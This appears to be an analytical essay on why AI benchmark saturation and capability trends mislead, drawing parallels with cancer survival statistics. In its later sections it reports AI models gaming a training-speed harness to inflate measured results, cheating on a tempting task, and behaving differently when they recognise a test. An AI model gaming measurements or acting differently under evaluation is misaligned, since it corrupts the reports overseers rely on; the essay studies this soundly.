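The usual figures for time to saturation come from Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020). AI systems took about 18 years to match humans on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), about six years to pass them on ImageNet (a set of labeled photographs), and about a year on GLUE (a collection of language exercises). Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) updated the data with newer benchmarks, including GLUE's replacement, SuperGLUE, which lasted even less time. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) republished the chart for a general audience. Its data stop in 2023, and the next update is due in January 2027.

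The chart puts every benchmark on one scale:

position = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

Every line starts at −1, which represents the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and reaches 0 at human level. This scaling hides the size of the initial gap between models and humans. Suppose humans score 90% on two benchmarks, and the starting scores are 85% on one and 25% on the other. A three-point gain closes more than half of the gap on the first benchmark and less than a twentieth of it on the second.

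After GPT-3, researchers also began testing models with few or no worked examples. Contextual AI says this made the newer curves slightly less steep, so progress looked slower.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a more recent chart and says that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months", though later in the same chapter it says that harder tests often stay useful for a few years. Epoch AI gives a range of one to three years. The Stanford chart shows the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human score, and by that measure SWE-bench Verified was close to 100% in 2025. The best raw score was still 80.9% in early 2026, so anyone who reads the chart as raw scores will think the benchmark was saturated months before it was.

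### Three launch dates for SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had been public since October 2023 as part of the full SWE-bench. OpenAI released them as a separate benchmark in August 2024, after reviewers had screened out many unfair tasks. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0% when Vals AI ran the benchmark.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studies the benchmarks that companies featured in their 2025 announcements. It gives a third launch date for Verified by counting it among the benchmarks published in 2025, which looks like a mistake.

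| Start of the clock | Why start there | Time to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The tasks became public | 32 months |
| August 2024 | OpenAI relaunched them as Verified | 22 months |
| 2025 | Baack and colleagues' publication year | At most 17 months |

Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts the time to saturation by almost a third, even though no scores change. In cancer screening the bias comes from starting the clock earlier, which makes survival look longer, but both errors make progress look better than it was.

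Either of the first two dates is defensible. October 2023 suits measuring how long the tasks stayed hard, because developers could practice on them from then. The relaunch date suits measuring how long the screened benchmark was useful, but GPT-4o already scored 33.2% by then, so starting there leaves out the first third of the climb. The main danger is a chart that dates old benchmarks from when their tasks became available and new ones from their relaunch.

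The time it takes to build a benchmark can also shorten its measured lifespan. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham says a benchmark can be saturated on the day of its release because work on it began four months earlier and the models caught up. Its lifespan, measured from release, would be zero. Academic publishing can add to the delay. Baack and colleagues write that major AI conferences take five to six months from submission to publication, although early online versions shorten this.

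The stopping point is just as flexible. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) treats 80% accuracy as saturation. Verified had passed 80% by early 2026, within about 18 months of its relaunch, but took 22 months to reach 95%.

### How hard the benchmark was at launch

Even with consistent dates, the time a benchmark takes to saturate depends on its design as well as on the speed of AI progress. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores take about 11 months to rise from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, although the two benchmarks have the same difficulty rating on the index.

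The starting score matters too. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that new benchmarks start with the best models scoring between 0.1% and 10%. It also reports a more extreme suggestion from Press, the SWE-bench co-creator, to write questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Under the formula used for the index, the time to reach a given score is

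years = ln(final odds / starting odds) / (slope × points gained per year)

With a slope of 0.1 and 14 points a year, a benchmark that starts at 10% reaches 95% in 3.7 years, while one that starts at 0.1% takes seven years. Benchmark lifespans could therefore halve or double just because designers changed how hard they made their tests.

This partly supports the claim of faster progress. If designers now aim for lower starting scores, benchmarks should last longer, which would make shorter lifespans more impressive. Scores on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam still rose by 30 points in one year, according to Stanford HAI.

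Some of the early rise in a benchmark's scores can come from how its designers chose the tasks. On Meta AI's platform Dynabench, people write examples until they fool a particular model, and those examples become the next test. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate tasks, and a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 500 tasks and no chance of solving the others. The designer lets the model try each task once and keeps the 800 it fails. Its score at launch is zero because the designer removed every task it solved. If the same model tries again, it solves about 40% of the 300 solvable tasks that remain, which is about 120 of the 800, for a score of 15%.

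Anyone who compared the next model with that zero would credit it with 15 points the old model could have scored. A designer can prevent this by rerunning the old model on the chosen tasks and publishing that score as the starting point.

### Benchmarks that never make the chart

A list of times to saturation can only include benchmarks that models have already solved, which makes the lifespans of recent benchmarks look short even if nothing has changed. Suppose that three new benchmarks appear at the start of every year, and that models always need one year to solve the first, three years for the second and five for the third. Someone charts these times at the end of 2026 and leaves out the unsolved benchmarks.

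| Year of launch | Times to saturation on the chart | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1, 3 and 5 years | 3 years |
| 2023 | 1 and 3 years | 2 years |
| 2025 | 1 year | 1 year |

The average time to saturation falls from three years to one, even though benchmarks last as long as before. A fairer comparison would use the share of all benchmarks that models solve within a year of launch, which is one third for every launch year in this example. Cancer statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they keep those patients in the calculation.

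*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Models from at least one of the companies had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. A chart of only the solved benchmarks would have left out those 25, which were almost half of the sample and nearly all recent.

Other benchmarks disappear because people stop using them. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases from 2025, and 38.5% of them appeared in only one release, though the data don't show why. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found that companies often use a benchmark less once their models do well on it, so its record could stop at 90% and never reach 95%. A company might also drop a benchmark because its models do badly on it, which would remove a long lifespan from the chart and make saturation look faster.

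An older and much larger survey gives some idea of what the famous examples leave out. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 language and vision benchmarks. Only 51% had results from at least three points in time. They sorted 1,079 curves with a longer record by shape. About 43% resembled steady growth, 35% flattened early, and 22% stalled for a long time before a sudden rise. Early flattening was common, but it wasn't the typical pattern. (Some of those curves may have flattened because researchers lost interest, and all of this predates ChatGPT.)

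### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study of saturation, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are tied but well below that score, the benchmark has only stagnated.

They chose 60 text-only benchmarks, mainly from the reports of large AI developers and from highly cited papers. A benchmark found in developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. The team then added others to cover more languages and formats. For each benchmark they took the gap between the first and fifth models and divided it by the gap's standard error, which gives R. Their saturation index is

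index = e^(−R²)

A tie gives an index of 1, and a clear gap gives an index near 0. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error accounts for the number of tasks. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. On Vals AI's leaderboard for Verified, the first and fifth models score 97.0% and 95.4%, which gives an index of 0.92, or very high saturation. Counting all 500 tasks gives 0.17, or low saturation. When the team used the full number of tasks, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

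The index also measures only whether the top models are tied. Five models stuck at 20% would get a high value, so some of the 29 may have stagnated.

Saturation was only slightly more common among older benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If benchmarks of every generation saturated at the same steady rate, the difference would be much larger. Assuming the newest group is a year old on average, more than 90% of benchmarks would be saturated after five years at that rate.

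One explanation is that newer benchmarks do saturate faster, as the popular charts suggest. Another is that the study included only benchmarks that companies kept reporting, so old ones that saturated quickly may be missing from the sample. The study can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because it shows which benchmarks were saturated at one point in time, but not when they became saturated.

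In a joint analysis, benchmark age and the number of tasks were the factors most consistently related to saturation. The link with the number of tasks is partly built into the formula, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks kept it private, which is too few to settle the question.

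### When the delay before publication shrinks

Dates cause a different problem on charts that follow models instead of benchmarks. METR, for instance, plots each time horizon against the model's release date, but the developer finished the model earlier. A constant delay between finishing and release moves every point right by the same amount, so the slope doesn't change. If the delay shrinks over time, later points move less than earlier ones and the trend looks steeper.

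Suppose developers finish a series of models over 24 months, the models' true time horizon doubles every seven months, and the delay before publication falls steadily from six months to two.

| | Finished | Published, constant delay | Published, shrinking delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Middle model | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 16 |
| Last model | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 26 |
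| First to last | 24 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5.8 months |

The same improvement now fits into 20 months, so the measured doubling time is 7 × 20/24, or 5.8 months. If the delay had grown from two months to six, the measured doubling time would have been 8.2 months. The distortion can't last forever because a delay can't fall below zero, and it is smaller on charts that cover more time. Over five years, the same four-month reduction in delay would change a seven-month doubling time only to about 6.5 months.

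There is little public evidence on the delay between a model's training and its release. Epoch AI says weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. A forum discussion, *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, puts the gap between the end of GPT-4's main training phase and its release at seven months. Estimates in the discussion for one Claude model range from two to nine months, depending partly on which stage of training had ended. The title implies that delays are growing, but one participant thought they had been stable or shrinking.

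Companies have working models before the public sees them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. But this doesn't show whether the usual delay between having a working model and releasing it has changed.

METR's trend from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 covers 32 months of release dates. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had fallen steadily from seven months to two, the developers would have finished those models 37 months apart, and METR's doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 151. This rough correction is probably too large, because OpenAI spent part of GPT-4's seven months on further training. Even with this correction, time horizons would still be growing more than fivefold a year.

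Claims about sudden jumps are more fragile. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's internal capability index, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. That is a rate of 48 points a year. If the delay between completion and release had been one month longer for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos Preview, the models would have been finished three months apart, and the rate would be 32. The choice of where the acceleration starts matters even more. Anthropic estimates that growth sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it starts with Opus 4.6.

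### The o3 that nobody could use

On December 20, 2024, almost four months before OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of the model had solved 75.7% of 100 non-public puzzles. With 172 times as much compute, it solved 87.5%.

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

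The released o3 scored 53%, almost 23 points below the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products and with less compute available. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. Any of these differences could explain the drop.

The choice of date greatly changes how fast scores appear to rise. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, o1 had reached at most 32%. Since o1 also came out in December 2024, a chart that uses the preview shows a rise from 32% to 75.7% within one month, whereas a chart of released models shows a rise from 32% to 53% in about four months.

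The December score measures what a developer could build, and the April score measures what the public could use. A chart is misleading if it dates its older models by release and its newest by preview, because the newest model then has almost no delay and the line turns sharply upward at the end. Plotting the preview's score at the April release date would be worse, because the model that scored 75.7% was never sold.

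### Abilities discovered late

Sometimes a model has an ability well before a test reveals it. Kowatek describes how, before o3, the researcher Jeremy Berman reached 53% on ARC-AGI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The released o3 later got the same score on its medium setting. Berman's harness ran code and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidate solutions and produces variations on them. His result moves the date when a model first existed that could score 53% with a suitable harness from April 2025 back to 2024.

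Much of that ability may have come from the harness rather than from Claude, since ARC Prize notes that simple brute-force search could have solved up to 50% of the puzzles years earlier. Nobody could have used the combination before Berman built it. The clock could reasonably start at the model's release or at the first working system, depending on whether it is meant to date the model's ability or the availability of the combined system.

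The testing protocol can delay the discovery of an ability. If time horizons double every seven months, and a better harness or a larger token budget doubles an old model's horizon, the abilities at that level existed seven months earlier than the chart shows. If every model gained equally, the slope would not change. But if evaluators retest only the newest models, the older ones keep their low scores and the chart shows a jump partly caused by the new protocol.

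MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, may be the next example. It asks models to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and the largest programs have around 100,000 lines. In the podcast discussion, its lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, says the best models could not finish the hardest tasks with budgets of up to about a billion tokens. His best guess, though a very uncertain one, is that the same models could finish them with more tokens. If he is right, a chart that dates the ability by the first successful test will show when someone decided to pay for enough tokens.

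## Where the comparison with medicine fails

A model that could finish a MirrorCode task with a larger token budget resembles a patient with an undetected tumor. But models also differ from patients, and some of these differences make a misleading trend harder to catch, while others make it easier.

### A total that moves

When doctors move patients from one stage to another, overall survival stays the same. So if survival improves in every stage but not overall, the improvement came from reclassifying patients. Benchmarks rarely allow this check, because their maintainers add and delete tasks as well as relabeling them. METR's January revision removed 15 tasks and added 73, so the totals before and after it cover different sets of tasks.

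The number of patients isn't always fixed in medicine either. Suppose 100 people a year develop symptoms of a certain cancer and 50 of them die of it within five years, so survival is 50%. A screening program then finds harmless tumors in another 100 people. Five-year survival rises to 75%, although the same 50 people die. Checking overall survival can reveal that a fixed group of patients was re-sorted, but not that new patients were added, and additions are the usual problem with benchmarks.

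The nearest substitute is the set of tasks that two versions share. Suppose a benchmark keeps 60 of its 100 tasks and replaces the other 40. An old model scored 40% on the old version, and a new model scores 70% on the new one. On the 60 shared tasks, the old model solved 30 (50%) and the new one solves 36 (60%). The models differ by 10 points on identical tasks, compared with 30 points between the headline scores.

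The shared tasks are the oldest ones, so models are more likely to have seen them in training and may already solve most of them. Even so, METR's two suites share 102 unchanged tasks, which is enough for a useful comparison.

### Deaths as a check on survival

Cancer researchers have a stronger check, which is to count deaths in the whole population. A scan can change a patient's stage and date of diagnosis, but it can't change whether the patient has died. (The cause of death is a little less independent, because a doctor who knows about a tumor may be more likely to blame it.)

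In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then a candidate for US president, said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and would have been only 44% in England. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* explains that this comparison was misleading because the gap came from screening, which the United States had and Britain did not.

*Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000), the best-known test of survival rates against death rates, compared American figures from 1950 and 1995 for the 20 most common types of solid tumor. Five-year survival rose for all 20, from 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer to 50 for prostate cancer. Death rates fell for 12 and rose for the other eight.

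If better treatment had caused the survival gains, the cancers with the largest gains should also have had the largest falls in deaths, but the correlation between the two was 0.00. Survival gains did correlate with growth in the number of diagnosed cases (0.49), and Welch and colleagues concluded that the gains mostly reflected changes in diagnosis.

That conclusion became textbook material, but it is flawed because deaths depend on how many people get a disease as well as on how well doctors treat it. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, give the example of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the United States. Between 1975 and 2000, deaths rose from 5.6 to 7.9 per 100,000 people a year, but new cases rose faster, from 11 to 20, so deaths per new case fell from 0.51 to 0.40. Five-year survival rose from 47% to 70% over the same period.

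Maruvka and colleagues repeated the comparison using deaths per new case. In every group they studied, from the United States and four Nordic countries, cancers with larger survival gains tended to have larger falls in this ratio, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.88. Lichtenberg's reexamination, also titled *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, likewise found a strong link in American and Australian data after controlling for growth in new cases.

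But dividing deaths by new cases makes the measure vulnerable to overdiagnosis again. In the screening example above, deaths per new case fall from 0.5 to 0.25 although nobody has benefited. Maruvka and colleagues looked separately at cancers with no increase in new cases, and the link mostly held, so the survival gains were probably not purely artificial. This doesn't fully rule out overdiagnosis, since a true decline in a disease could hide a growing number of harmless cases.

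The death rate alone understated progress. It is still a better check than the survival rate, which could overstate progress, because scanning more people does not by itself lower the death rate.

### Working speed as a check on scores

A benchmark has no independent record, like a death certificate, to check its scores against, because the test itself produces the score. Sometimes the model can also interfere with the measurement. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to speed up the training of an image-recognition program, and every one of them also tried to change what the test harness measured. The harness showed improvements of 22% to 23% over two different baselines, but these figures included changes that improved the measured result without making training faster.

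An independent check would have to come from outside the benchmark, and one candidate is a randomized trial of how much faster people work with AI. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software they already worked on, randomly allowing or banning AI tools for each task. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterward the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

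The same paper contrasts this with a trial in which programmers hired through a freelancing site built a simple web server 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It plausibly attributes the difference to the complexity of the tasks, but METR's programmers also knew their own code very well, which left less for an assistant to add. A trial's result depends on its tasks, people and tools, much as a benchmark score depends on its protocol.

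METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the first results in February:

| Trial | Programmers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

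A line through the first two rows would show AI going from slowing programmers down to speeding them up within a year. That may well have happened, and METR thinks AI probably did speed up programmers by then. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Both of the later intervals include zero, and the trial had changed. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

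The outside check, a trial of how much time AI saves, has a mix effect when programmers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time needed for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20% of the total time. If the programmer holds back two of those four, the trial will measure a saving of only 12.5%. As AI improves, people will probably hold back more of these tasks, so the trial will increasingly understate progress.

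A fixed task removes that choice. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours of active work making a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a pilot with one task, and a fixed task with an automatic measurement is still a benchmark, though its harness now includes people.

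Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial, but the 2025 trial shows how wrong their answers can be. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because they spent some of the saved time on less important tasks. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

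### Output as a check on speed

Working speed is itself an intermediate measure, a bit like survival time. Most people want faster programmers because they want more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that adopted them later or never. After a firm adopted AI agents, its programmers added 30% more lines of code. They completed only slightly more issues and projects, a rise that could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

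Firms can also make output look larger or smaller by changing how they divide it up. If programmers using AI bundled more work into each issue, output could grow while the number of issues stayed the same. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to estimate how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average estimate.

As in Welch and colleagues' results, a figure that is easy to count rose a lot while the final outcome barely moved. But the cause here seems to be a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. A firm's output could stay flat because its reviewers can't keep up, even if models are writing far more useful code than before. Flat output therefore can't show that a rise in benchmark scores was an artifact.

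A randomized trial with researchers has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on 400 social scientists who received free access to its coding agent, Claude Code, for two months. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, though six months is a short time to finish a paper. The control group could also use AI, and 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given access.

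Another approach is to judge whether a model's work is good enough to replace an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Such a test is closer to ordinary use than an exam is, but someone still has to pick the tasks and judge the results, so a change of judge could raise or lower the scores.

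### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics offers outcomes that changing how a test is scored cannot produce. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and found all the steps valid.

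A proof checker can still approve a proof of the wrong statement. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, but people must confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library confirmed this for the Riemann hypothesis proof the day after it was announced, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

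Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very hard to dispute compared with most benchmark results. The hidden tests in SWE-bench can require a function name that the instructions never mention, whereas mathematicians have known for 167 years what a proof of the hypothesis must show. Claude also couldn't have memorized the answer, since nobody had one. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI systems have gained an ability they didn't have a few years ago.

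It is much weaker evidence of the speed of that gain or of what the model can do on its own. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result came from a mathematician and a model working together. Another mathematician, or the same one with a worse harness, might have failed.

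How much a developer spends can also affect when a problem is solved. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, and an article Williams links to puts the cost in the millions. Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result. If someone had spent as much on an earlier model, the first solution might have come sooner.

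Another difference is that an AI result can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem, and the problems are independent. A company that tries 10 of them has about a 10% chance of solving at least one, while a company that tries 300 has a 95% chance. The second company could announce a breakthrough even though both used the same model. A death rate avoids this because it divides the number of deaths by the number of people who could have died.

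For the most famous problems, successes can be counted against a fixed list. Both of these problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. Six were still open at the start of 2026, and AI has now helped solve at least two. Nobody chose those six with today's models in mind, so selective reporting of successes can't explain much of this result. But six problems are too few to show a trend. Longer lists, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, would help if developers reported their failures and budgets along with their successes.

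### The model or the system

A better harness makes an AI system more useful as soon as someone installs it, whereas a scan actually extends a patient's life only if it leads a doctor to choose a better treatment.

A change of harness raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite about tenfold. The whole gain is an artifact as a measure of how much the model improved, but it is real for a company that wants to know how many bugs it can fix with GPT-4. Other protocol changes raise scores without improving the model or making it more useful.

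| Change that raises a score | Has the model improved? | Has the system improved? |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected answer key | No | No |
| A larger share of easy tasks | No | No |
| A better harness | No | Yes, for anyone who can use that harness |
| A larger token budget | No | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Credit for any correct answer out of several | No | Only if the user can tell which answer is right |

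Someone who wants to know what a new training method achieved needs the middle column. An employer choosing software or a government worried about what attackers can do today needs the last column. Forecasters need to keep the two columns separate, because harnesses may not keep improving at the same rate as models.

The effect of a change in testing can't be separated perfectly from improvement in the model. In the invented example from the first section, a new tool added 5 points to the old model's score and 15 to the new one's. The extra 10 points required both the tool and the better model. Developers train models to use tools, so attributing all 15 points to the testing would understate the new model's improvement.

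### Testing the same subject twice

Pfister's team could stage the same lung cancer patients twice but could not treat them again. AI evaluators can run an unchanged model through both tests in full, as often as their budgets allow. METR considers this one of the main advantages of benchmarks, because a finished benchmark is cheap to re-run with one choice changed at a time.

An AI evaluator can measure a bias that a cancer researcher often has to estimate, as long as the developer keeps the model available.

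Trials with people are harder to repeat than benchmarks. A programmer who has spent eight hours speeding up a program can't start fresh on the same task with a different model, so METR had to compare separate participants. In a few years, researchers may also struggle to find programmers who still work without AI. The measures closest to mortality are therefore the hardest to repeat, so evaluators have to choose between outcomes people care about and tests they can re-run.

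### Subjects that recognize the test

A tumor looks the same on a scan whether or not the patient is in a study, but a model may have trained on the test's answers and can increasingly detect that it is being tested. In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake.

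Awareness of being tested seems to influence what models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings. They judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

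A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change. The models worked on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that told them they were in a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
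| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The newer model cheated less often than the older one, and adding one sentence to the instructions widened the gap from 23 points to 46, doubling the apparent progress in honesty. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one artificial task and one change to the instructions, which peralice picked as the most telling of those in an earlier experiment.

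A same-model re-run can measure the effect of such a sentence, as this one did, but it can't show how a model behaves when nothing suggests a test, because the re-run is a test too. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, although they don't hold the tasks fixed. The problem is probably worse for tests of conduct than for tests of skill, since a model that recognizes a skill test still has to solve the tasks.

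### Errors in both directions

In the cancer studies, both errors made progress look better than it was because doctors kept getting better at finding tumors. The same arithmetic can also make progress look worse. If a hospital lost its new scanner, some patients would be classified as early-stage again, and mean survival would fall in both stages.

Changes in AI testing can bias results in either direction. Corrected answer keys usually raise scores, while harder tasks lower them. Artificial Analysis twice changed its index in ways that lowered the top score, although no model had become worse, and METR's second trial of programmers probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Correcting for such errors can therefore make a trend steeper, whereas someone who had learned about them only from medicine would expect every correction to shrink it.

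### Why the comparison is still useful

With this many differences, it would be reasonable to drop the comparison with medicine and instead tell evaluators to change one thing at a time, as textbooks on experiments advise.

The medical cases still show how to separate a change in measurement from a change in the subject after the data have been collected. Feinstein's team regrouped patients by symptoms, which new scanners could not change. Pfister's team kept the same patients and changed only the diagnostic data. Both held the subject fixed and varied only the measurement, as re-running the same model under a different test does. This method doesn't require a fixed total or an equivalent of a death rate, and it works whether the bias raises or lowers scores.

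Welch and colleagues doubt survival trends, but they accept five-year survival as a valid measure for comparing treatments within a randomized trial, where doctors diagnose both groups in the same way. Benchmark scores are likewise much better for comparing two models under one protocol than for comparing models across several years of changing protocols.

Medical experience also shows that a safeguard can introduce its own error, as the stage-by-stage survival tables did, and the general advice doesn't include this warning. AI evaluators take a similar precaution when they report scores by difficulty band, so they need to check that each band still contains the same tasks.
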